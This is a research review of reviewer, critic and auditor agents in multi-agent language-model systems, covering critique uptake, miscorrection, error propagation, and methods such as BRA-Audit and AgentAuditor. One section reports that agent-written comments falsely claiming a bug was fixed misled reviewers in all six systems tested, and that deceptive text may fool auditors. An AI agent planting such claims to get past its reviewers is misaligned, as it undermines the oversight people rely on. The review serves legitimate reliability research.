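Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, measured uptake directly on 4,181 competition problems. They compared two systems in which gpt-oss-120b, a larger open OpenAI model, played every role. In the first, a pipeline, a planner outlines a solution, a worker carries it out, and a reviewer either approves the answer or sends it back with advice. In the second, called broadcast, three agents discuss a shared answer and must all approve it.

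Both systems could submit up to three answers, and an evaluator with the answer key told them when one was wrong. Accuracy on the first submission is the fairer measure of review, because later submissions benefit from the evaluator's feedback. Even without a reviewer, a single agent's accuracy rose from 57.4% on its first submission to 78.8% within three.

Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 835 problems with Google's Gemma 3 27B. In the table, uptake is the share of correct rejections after which the system changed its answer.

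| | Pipeline, gpt-oss | Broadcast, gpt-oss | Pipeline, Gemma | Broadcast, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 86.1% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 72.2% |
| Uptake | 33.6% | 93.5% | 9.2% | 74.2% |
| Correct rejections that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% | 0.9% | 17.4% |
| Right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% | 43.4% | 38.3% |
| Right within three submissions | 85.2% | 89.2% | 65.6% | 58.7% |

With gpt-oss-120b, the pipeline was less accurate even though its reviewer was more precise. The worker received the critique in a separate advice field and could leave its answer unchanged. In one case, the reviewer proposed a corrected answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. The broadcast agents could not ignore a critique so easily because it was part of a discussion that had to end in agreement.

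The same difference made the pipeline safer when the reviewer was wrong. It kept 92% of the correct answers its reviewer rejected, compared with 71% for broadcast.

A correct rejection was 5.6 times as likely to lead to a repair in broadcast as in the pipeline, but only 2.8 times as likely to change the answer. The remaining twofold difference arose because roughly 31% of changed answers became right in broadcast, compared with roughly 15% in the pipeline.

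Differences in uptake may explain even less of the gap in accuracy. Review corrected 11.0% of wrong answers in the pipeline and made 3.5% of right ones wrong, compared with 25.7% and 6.5% in broadcast. The net gain was 5.8 percentage points in the pipeline and 6.7 in broadcast. These rates imply that about 64% of the pipeline's answers were wrong before review, compared with about 41% of broadcast's, although both figures are inflated because retries on difficult problems count separately. Much of broadcast's lead therefore seems to come from having better answers before review. Broadcast also used 54% more tokens than the pipeline.

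Yang and colleagues tried to raise uptake by requiring the worker to acknowledge each critique. Uptake instead fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, possibly because the worker could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Placing the critique directly in the worker's main context gave a final accuracy of 86.3%, slightly higher than the original pipeline's, even though uptake was lower, at 22.7%.

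The Gemma results are stronger evidence that higher uptake isn't always better. Broadcast again had much higher uptake and repair rates, but the pipeline was more accurate. Broadcast's first submissions were less accurate than a single unreviewed answer from Gemma (38.3% against 42.6%).

Ignoring a correct rejection is not always a mistake. Yang and colleagues call a rejection useful whenever the answer was wrong, even if the critique blamed the wrong step or suggested a bad fix. Poor advice attached to correct verdicts may partly explain the low uptake.

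### Revisions that end in another wrong answer

In Tanveer's experiment, miscorrection was as common as repair with gpt-oss-20b and more than twice as common with self-review. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. Between 53% and 94% of the answers that models changed ended up wrong. The lowest figure was for Gemini 2.5 Flash on graduate-level science questions, and the highest for a very small Llama model on grade-school mathematics.

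The models in this study either debated in groups of three or reviewed their own answers, with no separate reviewer. The researchers counted any changed answer as a "detection", so a model that changed its answer by chance, or because another agent disagreed, counted the same as one that found an error. The rate of changed answers in debates ranged from 1.3% to 21%, depending on the model and the benchmark.

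Tanveer's results are comparable. Of the answers that the worker changed, 74% (26 of 35) ended up wrong after self-review and 50% (12 of 24) after review by gpt-oss-20b.

Revisions can be mostly wrong without lowering accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged. In debates among copies of GPT-4.1 on a hard mathematics competition, 84% of changed answers were wrong after revision, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Voting among the agents probably helped, but correcting a few answers is enough to raise accuracy when most of the changed answers were wrong beforehand.

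Wrong revisions lower accuracy only when they replace a right answer. Nilayam and colleagues report that such revisions were under 2% of all changes, but one of their results is inconsistent with that. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to the graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.7% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. Each question has only one correct option, so these changes all corrected wrong answers and should have raised accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy fell by 2 points.

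About 9% of all answers, or around 40% of the changes, must therefore have gone from right to wrong, unless part of the drop came from answers that the grading program could not read. The main problem in this case may have been that right answers were made wrong, rather than that wrong ones were not fixed, so the two need to be counted separately.

### When the reviewer supplies the fact

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemistry questions, seems to contradict all this. Models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that a checker flagged, and the bottleneck was finding the errors. The checker was a conventional program rather than a language model. It picked out claims such as a compound's molecular formula and looked them up in scientific databases. When a claim disagreed with the database, the checker gave the model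 the recorded value, and the model answered again.

The checker caught 82% of errors in molecular formulas, and the models repaired 97% of those. The error rate fell from 22% to 4%. Polat and colleagues derive an identity for the remaining errors, equivalent to the accuracy identity, that predicts 4.5% from these rates.

Formation energies, which measure the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, were harder to check because the program had to find a number in the text and match it to the right compound. It caught only 19% of the wrong values, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%. The program caught none of the 57 wrong values from Qwen3-235B, so that model barely improved even though it had the most errors.

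Polat and colleagues then added a second check that did not use the database. It sampled several answers and flagged a value when the samples disagreed. This raised the detection rate for formation energies from 19% to at least 94%, but the error rate stayed the same or rose. Only 46% of the answers the models generated after these flags were correct. The new check also flagged 94% of the correct values from one model, Claude Sonnet 5.

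This comparison is the most useful for explaining the conflicting results because the models and questions stayed the same. In the second check, a model was told that its answer was doubtful but was not given the right one. Asking the models to criticize their own answers without tools was no better. For formation energies, this self-criticism made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

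Supplying a fact can introduce errors, since a model that readily accepts a reference will also accept a wrong or unsuitable one. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 initially answered all 35 questions about physical constants correctly, but their scores fell to 97.1% and 94.3% after correction. The drop disappeared once the researchers fixed an outdated reference value. In another test, the program flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property of semiconductors. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that differed from the database only because the database held theoretical calculations.

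Correcting a fact also does not guarantee a better final answer. On 52 tasks such as calculating a molar mass from a formula, accuracy was about the same when the program checked only the underlying facts (80%) as when it checked nothing (83%). Accuracy rose to 90% when the program also checked the final quantity.

### What the critique gives the worker

Arranging the studies by what the worker received makes the results easier to reconcile. The tasks and models differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

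| Source | What the worker received | Flagged wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | A truthful verdict, without an explanation | 17–41% |
| Yang and colleagues, pipeline | A critique in a separate field | 5% |
| Yang and colleagues, broadcast | A critique in a shared discussion | 29% |
| Tanveer, self-review | A critique from the worker's own model | 22% |
| Tanveer, gpt-oss-20b | A critique from another model | 44% |
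| Polat and colleagues | The recorded value | 80–97% |

After a rejection in the mathematics studies, the worker usually had to solve a problem it had already failed to solve. A critique can point to a faulty step, but the worker must still be able to replace that step and complete everything that follows. The main obstacle for olympiad problems under self-review was therefore correcting the error. In the chemistry study, the worker only had to accept and repeat the value it had received, so the main obstacle for formation energies was detecting the error.

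In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback on each wrong attempt without revealing the answer. The worker, the model solving the problems, could try again up to ten times. With Llama-4-Maverick as the worker on a set of competition problems, better critiques helped: it reached 73.3% with this feedback, compared with about 47% on the same problems when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

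The workers still fell short of the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the good feedback. Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that remained after ten rounds with two Claude models. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark and the model, to the worker's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but the workers may often be unable to use the feedback. The Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication with feedback, but no model exceeded 20% accuracy when the problems used unfamiliar arithmetic rules.

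Some failures after a rejection seem to come from models repeating their wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models could have eliminated the options they had already tried, but they often returned to the same one or two. Accuracy improved when the researchers generated 25 new answers and discarded those that repeated earlier mistakes.

A critique can also help by locating the first error and giving evidence of it. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a solution into claims and checks them in order, using mathematical software where needed. It stops at the first failed claim, and the worker redoes the solution from there. For example, if a solution uses *x*² = 4 but continues only with *x* = 2, checking that step shows that *x* = −2 is missing. Substituting the final answers into the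 original equation would not reveal the error, because those answers satisfy it.

The system averaged 63.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for the best rival method. Zou and colleagues did not separate the effect of locating the error from the effects of the software and the repeated checks. Knowing the location may not be enough by itself, because in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* all three models became worse at correcting an error when they were given hints about its location.

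### Repairing an answer or starting again

A critique that improves repair may still not be worth using if a fresh attempt would do as well. Li and Li (2026) tested this in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* with formal proofs, which a program can check with complete reliability. When a Qwen model could see its failed proof, correct error reports helped it more than wrong ones. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover, showed no clear benefit.

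Repairing failed proofs showed no advantage over new attempts for either model, over up to 64 attempts with equal numbers of tokens, but this part of the study covered only 11 problems. Li and Li suggest that seeing a failed attempt lowers performance, which can cancel the benefit of a correct error report. If so, the worker may do better to discard the answer after a reliable rejection and start again without the critique.

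Fresh attempts work only if the model can sometimes produce the right answer. For formation energies, Polat and colleagues found that generating eight answers and choosing among them left an error rate of 21%, compared with 24% for correction. For molecular formulas, correction did better. They explain that a model that has never learned a formula is unlikely to produce it in any number of attempts.

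## Auditors that stop errors spreading between agents

An agent that receives another agent's output often can't tell an invented fact from a checked one. If a planning agent misreads a deadline, the scheduling agent produces a wrong timetable without making any mistake of its own. To stop such errors from spreading, a reviewer agent can inspect messages and results while the system is still running. Papers on this problem often call this agent an auditor.

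*From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an error as having spread when another agent adopts it as a premise, not when an agent only repeats it. Such errors rarely cause a crash. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) defines 15 types of fault for testing multi-agent systems. It notes that agents coordinate in ordinary language, so a misread instruction can pass between them without triggering any software error.

### The Inspector and the Challenger

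In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether a reviewer could contain such errors. They used six existing multi-agent systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each faulty in one of two ways. The first method rewrote the agent's role description so that the agent would make subtle mistakes. The second intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, corrupted a fifth of the lines in each. The other agents did not know about the fault.

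The damage depended on how the team was organized. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to one another, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent sits above several others. Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top, which could compare several versions of the same work. The advantage may therefore come from duplicated work as much as from hierarchy. The study also tested only two systems with each structure, and one linear and one flat system could only write code, the task that suffered most.

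They then tried two remedies. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The Challenger is an addition to every agent's role description that lets the agent dispute what it receives. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester.

| Fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
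|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty role description | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Corrupted messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that the two remedies recovered "up to 96.4% errors made by faulty agents", which sounds like a detection rate. The body of the paper defines the figure as the share of lost performance that the system regained:

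(75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%

It is also the best result. With corrupted messages, the same combination recovered 93%. Neither figure measures how many faulty messages the Inspector detected, because missing a harmless error would not affect the score.

The Challenger alone recovered 83% of the loss from the faulty role description and 88% of the loss from corrupted messages. The Inspector alone recovered 95% and 76%. Most of the loss could therefore be recovered without adding an agent, although the agents that challenged the faulty one already had separate contexts from it. With no planted fault, the two remedies together added only 0.6 points, so the experiment offers little evidence that they help with mistakes agents make on their own.

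Planted faults can also be too easy to notice. In one case, an agent spotted an inserted bug and asked for a correction, which also fixed an older bug. Three of the six systems did better when 60% of the lines in a corrupted message were wrong than when 40% were, because the other agents were more likely to ask for a new version.

### How far an error travels

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent drew a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the failed runs by Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system, the record contained evidence against the error that no agent had used. An auditor given only the final answer cannot find this evidence.

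*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared an error that enters at one agent with an error in the input that all the agents share. The study tested six team designs and three Qwen models on questions that require combining several documents. Depending on the model, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the bad input, and by 16 to 27 points when the error was in the shared input. An auditor that looks for disagreements between agents could easily miss an error in the shared input, because every agent has the same false information. To catch it, the auditor would need to check the input against an outside source.

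The agent whose output looks worst may only be passing on someone else's mistake. To find the source, Yu and colleagues compare each agent with a healthy reference run and subtract the decline that earlier agents explain:

unexplained decline = agent's decline − sum of (weight × decline of each agent that feeds it)

The weights come from earlier test runs. When the researchers disabled one agent, their method located it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that used only each agent's own change. In another test, restoring the instructions of only the agent the formula selected raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the healthy system's 32%. Because the method needs a reference run, it is more suited to testing a system before deployment than to auditing it live.

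### Where and when to audit

An auditor that checks only at the end has to read a long record, and by then a lot of work may depend on the error. Auditing every agent in every round avoids both problems but takes more computation and gives more chances for false alarms. A compromise is to audit only at selected points.

Developers can also choose whether the other agents wait for the verdict. In Liang, Gan and colleagues' *COCO* (2025), a monitor runs while the workflow continues. If it finds an error, the system returns to a saved state and the agent tries again with a description of what went wrong. Running the monitor in parallel reduces waiting, but later agents may already have used the faulty output. It also did not always prevent delays. On difficult arithmetic, the average response took 15.6 seconds without a monitor, 15.0 with a Llama monitor and 22.7 with a Qwen monitor.

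Liang and colleagues also tested workers with monitors that used the same model or a different one. Averaged over four benchmarks, a Qwen worker scored 69.9% without a monitor, 74.2% with a Qwen monitor and 74.4% with a Llama monitor. A Llama worker scored 58.1% without a monitor, 58.5% with a Llama monitor and 63.6% with a Qwen monitor. The Qwen monitor's greater ability could explain the Llama worker's gain, but not why the Qwen worker did as well with the weaker Llama monitor as with a Qwen monitor. Using a different model may therefore have helped a little.

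### How BRA-Audit chooses its audit points

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) presents a system for deciding where to place a fixed number of audit calls. The system works in five steps.

1. After each round, it draws a dependency graph. Each node is a message, a tool result or another piece of work, and an arrow leads from it to any later work that used it.
2. It gives each node a weight, equal to the number of rounds since the last audit of the agent that produced it, multiplied by one plus the number of later nodes that depend on it.
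3. For each node, it adds up the node's own weight and the weights of all earlier nodes that can influence it without passing through an audit point. This sum is the node's unchecked exposure.
4. It selects the audit point that most reduces the total exposure of all nodes, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up the budget.
5. In the next round, the auditor at each selected point reads the work done since the previous audit points. If it finds no problem, later agents treat the output as trusted for that round. If it finds one, the system blocks the output, rolls back the affected work, runs it again and repeats the audit.

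For example, a chain of four messages, A → B → C → D, might come from agents that were all last audited one round ago. Three later messages depend on A, so its weight is 4. B, C and D have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The table shows how one audit point changes the exposure.

| Audit point | A | B | C | D | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
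| B | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 30 |

BRA-Audit would choose B because enough work comes before it to make it worth checking and enough comes after it to be worth protecting. Auditing D leaves the total unchanged because nothing depends on D. The formula therefore assigns no value to checking the answer the user receives, so BRA-Audit needs a separate rule that always audits the final agent in the last round.

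The calculation also assumes that the auditor is right. If the auditor at B misses an error in A, an auditor at D trusts B's output and does not check A. The weights do not account for which agents are most likely to make mistakes or which mistakes the auditor can detect.

### What BRA-Audit recovers and what it costs

Wang and colleagues instructed 20% of the agents in each team to supply false claims or corrupted results. They tested the teams on coordination puzzles (the AgentsNet benchmark), 150 logical reasoning questions and an open-ended task of generating research ideas. Most tests used a large Qwen model. The rival methods in the table are multi-agent debate; PeerGuard, which has agents inspect one another as they interact; and TrinityGuard, which uses monitors assigned in advance. Token counts are in thousands.

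| Method | Coordination score | Tokens | Reasoning accuracy | Tokens | Research score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agents, no audit | 0.816 | 26.7 | 92.0% | 5.4 | 0.897 | 23.0 |
| Faulty agents, no audit | 0.441 | 39.5 | 39.3% | 6.8 | 0.377 | 29.1 |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 | 54.5 | 86.0% | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 | 55.0 | 86.0% | 8.3 | 0.808 | 37.9 |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 | 65.8 | 88.7% | 10.1 | 0.908 | 47.3 |
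| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 | 76.1 | 93.3% | 13.8 | 0.925 | 60.5 |

BRA-Audit recovered most or all of the lost performance. The paper highlights that it used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens than PeerGuard and debate, but both of those methods scored higher on all three tasks. BRA-Audit also used 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as a healthy team with no auditor. None of the other methods compared audited only at the end, so the comparison does not measure how much performance that design, which would use fewer tokens, would have recovered.

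With debate, teams containing faulty agents scored higher than healthy teams without it. Debate must therefore help in some way besides undoing the planted faults, perhaps by correcting the agents' ordinary mistakes or by spending more computation on the task.

A test with random audit points helps separate the value of auditing from the value of choosing where to audit.

| Share of candidate points audited | Reasoning accuracy | Tokens | Research score | Tokens |
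|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.757 | 33.2 |
| 40%, random | 82.0% | 8.0 | 0.821 | 37.4 |
| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 86.0% | 8.2 | 0.902 | 38.5 |
| 60% | 87.3% | 9.6 | 0.906 | 42.9 |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11.3 | 0.897 | 46.8 |

Placing audits at random achieved 91% of BRA-Audit's improvement on the reasoning questions and 85% on the research task. Most of the benefit therefore came from having audits at all, and the graph calculation added a smaller amount with almost no overhead. On the reasoning questions, raising the audit frequency from 20% to 100% increased the auditors' token use from about 700 to 5,600, but this was partly offset by a drop in the tokens used by rollbacks from 2,800 to 900.

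False alarms are one reason not to audit everything. On teams without faulty agents, BRA-Audit raised no false alarms when it audited 20% of the points. At 40%, it raised them on 4.7% of reasoning questions and 6.0% of research tasks. When it audited every point, those rates rose to 12% and 16%, respectively.

The auditor's value depends on how often agents make serious errors. At the 40% setting, it raised reasoning accuracy by 46.7 points when some agents were faulty. If every false alarm turned a right answer into a wrong one, it would lower accuracy by 4.7 points in runs without faulty agents. In that worst case, it would improve average accuracy only if at least 9% of runs contained faults as serious as the planted ones. The real threshold is probably lower, because a false alarm leads to a rerun that may well give the right answer again.

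### Auditing the points where agents disagree

When several agents solve the same problem separately, an auditor can concentrate on the places where their reasoning differs. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) describes such a system, AgentAuditor. It splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Agents that reason alike share a branch, and the tree forks where they diverge. At each fork, the auditor receives the steps that led there and the next few steps on each side, then selects the branch with the better evidence.

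In one of the paper's examples, one branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another counted a person the problem had not mentioned. Each error sounded plausible within a full solution but was easier to see beside a branch without it.

Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote over the same answers. The next table splits the results on grade-school mathematics by whether the majority was right.

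| Method | Accuracy when the majority is right | Accuracy when only a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model judging the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The vote is correct only when the majority is. AgentAuditor got 2.7% of those cases wrong, but it got 65.4% of the cases in which a minority was right. It therefore beats the vote unless cases with a correct majority are more than about 24 times as common as those with a correct minority. It used 973 tokens per problem to decide, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read the full solutions, though counting votes uses none.

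AgentAuditor can only select from the reasoning it receives, so it cannot correct a mistake that every agent makes. Its gains were also smaller with stronger agents. On grade-school mathematics, it gained 3.3 to 4.1 points with a small Llama model and 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model. All the models in the study are small by 2026 standards, and frontier models may make even fewer errors for it to correct.

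### What "error amplification" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. The researchers compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent teams, agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized teams, a coordinator divided up the task, checked what the other agents returned and combined the results.

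The paper defines amplification in two ways. The task-level version is a simple ratio:

task-level amplification = team's error rate ÷ single agent's error rate

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level estimates, based on the tokens in execution logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams can't have given 17.2 times as many wrong answers as single agents, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time, and even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.9. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their results give 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) defines amplification differently, using scores for factual errors along a chain of agents, and a value below one means that errors shrink. Amplification figures from different papers are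 therefore not comparable.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of benchmark, model and team design. Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658) once they controlled for factors such as efficiency, the number of tools and the single agent's score. Higher amplification was associated with worse performance on tasks where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this association was not significant after correction for the 19 predictors tested.

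The null result is weak evidence that spreading errors do no harm. The researchers gave each team design a single amplification value and applied it to every model and benchmark, so the analysis had only five values. Those values also varied with other properties of the designs, such as the number of messages, which makes their effects hard to separate. The result does rule out reading the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 as a fourfold improvement in the work. Centralized teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and took 27.7 reasoning turns on average, while single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and took 7.2.

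Results on individual tasks differed widely from the averages. Centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where several agents could research separate questions at once. They did 50.3% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

### Why a coordinator is not an independent reviewer

The lower error amplification of centralized teams is only limited evidence for independent reviewer agents. The coordinator in these teams checks the other agents' work, but it also decides what the task requires, divides it up and writes the instructions. If it misunderstands the request, the other agents may carry out its plan perfectly, and their results will match what it expects. A reviewer in a fresh session with the original request might notice the misunderstanding.

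Mistakes in an agent that directs others can also do more harm. When Huang and colleagues planted faults in Camel, a two-agent system, it scored 25.3 on coding with the fault in the agent giving instructions and 29.3 with the fault in the agent following them. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the scores were 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

A coordinator may also detect a problem without resolving it. Magentic-One's coordinator keeps a ledger that flags when the team is stuck in a loop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that some detection occurred in 41% of its failed runs but, as with the low uptake in mathematics, did not lead to effective responses.

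The comparison by Kim and colleagues cannot isolate the value of checking, because centralized and independent teams also divided the work and exchanged information differently. Their tests with mixed models suggest that the coordinator's ability was not decisive. On web research, a weaker coordinator with stronger agents beat a stronger coordinator with weaker agents in all three model families. Adding a reviewer with no planning role to an independent team would test the value of checking more directly.

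### Text that misleads the reviewer

A reviewer reads text written by the agent it is checking, and that agent may be mistaken or hostile. Starting the reviewer in a fresh session removes the agent's conversation but not the claims in its work. In an example from Huang and colleagues, agents found a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code once it included a comment that the bug had been corrected. They report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

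Checks that do not depend on the worker's description are harder to mislead in this way. Planted syntax errors hardly affected Self-collaboration, which ran its code through an external compiler. But a compiler won't catch a program that runs but does the wrong thing.

Information about the other agents can mislead an auditor too. AgentAuditor's auditor receives the number of agents supporting each branch, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model may favor the more popular branch even when the evidence for it is weaker. They therefore trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches, varying which one had more support so that popularity was not a reliable clue. Hiding the counts would be simpler, but it would remove a signal that is often correct.

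In the BRA-Audit experiments, the auditors recovered most of the lost performance even though the faulty agents supplied misleading evidence. But those agents were told to make the task fail, not specifically to deceive the auditors, so the results probably overstate how well the auditors would withstand text written to deceive them. The harm a deceived auditor can do depends on what it can change. The Inspector rewrites every message in the system, so a misled Inspector could introduce errors anywhere. A reviewer that can only return a verdict leaves the original work intact for someone else to check.

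## Critics with veto power in a financial analysis system

Isotopes AI, an American company, runs a commercial system for financial analysis in which reviewer agents can reject another agent's work but cannot rewrite it. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its record over 522 production sessions. All five authors work for the company. They report two figures, both of which measure something narrower than they appear to: the reviewers, called critics, intercepted over 90% of errors before users saw them, and the overhead was 38.6%.

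### From the plan to the veto

The system has more than 50 specialized agents and handles a request in five stages:

1. A planner divides the request into steps and writes acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished work must meet.
2. The user approves the plan and its criteria. Nothing runs before this.
3. Writer agents produce code for each step, and a separate program runs it.
4. Critics compare the results with the criteria. The code critic looks for faulty code, the chart critic checks charts, and the output critic checks whether the result meets the user's request.
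5. If a critic objects, the writer tries again under the same plan. If repeated attempts fail, the system asks the user to change the plan.

Each critic has a veto in its own area, so the others cannot outvote it there. The criteria are fixed in advance, so the writer cannot lower the standard to fit its output.

The critics use models from different vendors than the writers do, in the hope that the critics' errors will be less correlated with the writers'. Writers start on fast, cheap models and switch to stronger ones after a rejection. A successful retry may therefore be due more to the stronger model than to the critique.

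### What each agent can see

The system filters messages by role. Planners receive the request and background material, executors receive the planned steps and earlier outputs, and critics receive the results of running the code. If a step takes three attempts, the agents that manage the plan receive the approved version but not the failed attempts or the discussion around them.

Remote code execution keeps most of the data out of the agents' contexts as well. An agent that needs data writes code to fetch and process it. The code runs on a separate system, which keeps the full result and returns a summary, the column names and a few sample rows. The agent can later request another summary of the same result, such as revenue by state after seeing only the total. Agents can therefore work with far more data than would fit in a context. The sample rows do expose language models to some raw data,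 although the paper states that raw data never reaches them.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues have not yet measured how much this isolation reduces errors, and it could also hide some errors from the critics. Ren and Ahn (2026) report in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* that limited input hid errors from the evaluator model for SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent that their team operates. To save money, they first showed the evaluator only the beginning and end of long reports, typically about 6% of the text. It judged about 90% of 20 reports to be free of internal conflicts. When it read the same reports in full, only one passed.

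### Nine invoices

In the paper's main example, the system had to match nine PDF invoices from three vendors with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic found a required field missing from each vendor's extracted data.

| Vendor | Missing field | Attempts needed | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Invoice number | 4 | No audit trail |
| Telecommunications | Date of issue | 2 | Expense in the wrong period |
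| Cloud services | Total in dollars | 2 | Blank amounts in later steps |

The three extraction steps needed five retries in all, and the other five steps passed the first time. The system then matched eight invoices, worth $4,678.25, and marked the ninth, for $425, as awaiting payment. The session took 12.8 minutes.

Without the critic, the later steps would have run normally on the incomplete data and produced plausible but wrong matches. But a short conventional program that checks for blanks in required columns could have found all three errors, so the example is better evidence for stating the required fields in advance than for using a language model to check them.

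### What counted as an error

The company's records sort the 522 sessions by how they ended.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed without a retry | 130 |
| Recovered through the code critic | 337 |
| Recovered through the chart critic | 7 |
| Recovered through the output critic | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 |

The paper gives a success rate of 90.8% after the code and chart critics and 92.1% after the output critic. Both figures include the 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to intercept. Of the other 392 sessions, the critics recovered 351, or 89.5%.

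The definition of an error matters more than that small correction. A session counted as having an error if a critic rejected something or the user disapproved of the result. No one compared the results with known correct answers, so a session with an error that neither the critics nor the user noticed counted as a success. If one in ten of the 481 successful sessions contained such an error, the critics would have recovered only 77% to 80% of the sessions with errors, depending on whether the unnoticed errors were in retried sessions or in sessions that passed the first time.

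Ren and Ahn warn against treating the absence of a complaint as success, because users who silently fail to get what they need are the first to leave. Their evaluation found problems in 55 of 107 sessions, in a sample weighted toward difficult ones, and checks for failed runs caught only 6 of the 55. Returning users repeated their request in the next session 39% of the time after a session that ended in failure, compared with 6% after a success. Isotopes could find some unreported failures by looking for repeated requests in its own records.

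The records can also overstate the number of errors. If a critic wrongly rejects sound work and later approves another version, the session counts as a recovery. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure false rejections, but expect wrongly rejected work to "converge toward approval" on later attempts. But approval doesn't show that the work is still correct. Mao and colleagues found that agents often damage correct work when someone wrongly faults it.

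The paper's claim that critics cut the error rate from 75% to 7.9% is based on two different measures. The first figure is the share of sessions that needed a retry, and the second is the share in which users rejected the finished work. An agent without critics would also fix some of its early mistakes, such as code that crashes, before delivering a result.

### How much each critic added

The paper attributes the system's reliability to several imperfect critics with different weaknesses. In support, it multiplies the rates at which errors passed each stage:

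0.75 × 0.122 × 0.854 ≈ 0.078

This matches the observed rejection rate of 7.9% because the three numbers are 392/522, 48/392 and 41/48, and their product is 41/522. The match therefore provides no evidence that the critics fail independently.

The code critic accounted for 337 of the 351 recoveries. It rarely overlapped with the chart critic because the two check different things, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether a second critic would find what the first one missed. The output critic is a better test because it reviews work that has already passed the others. It recovered 7 of the remaining 48 sessions, or 14.6%.

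Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the 41 user rejections to ambiguous requests, personal preferences and unusual cases, and call 7.9% a practical floor for automated review. They do not count the rejections by cause and did not test a different set of critics. The rejections show a limit of criteria agreed in advance, since the critics had approved work that users did not want.

### The overhead and the missing rival

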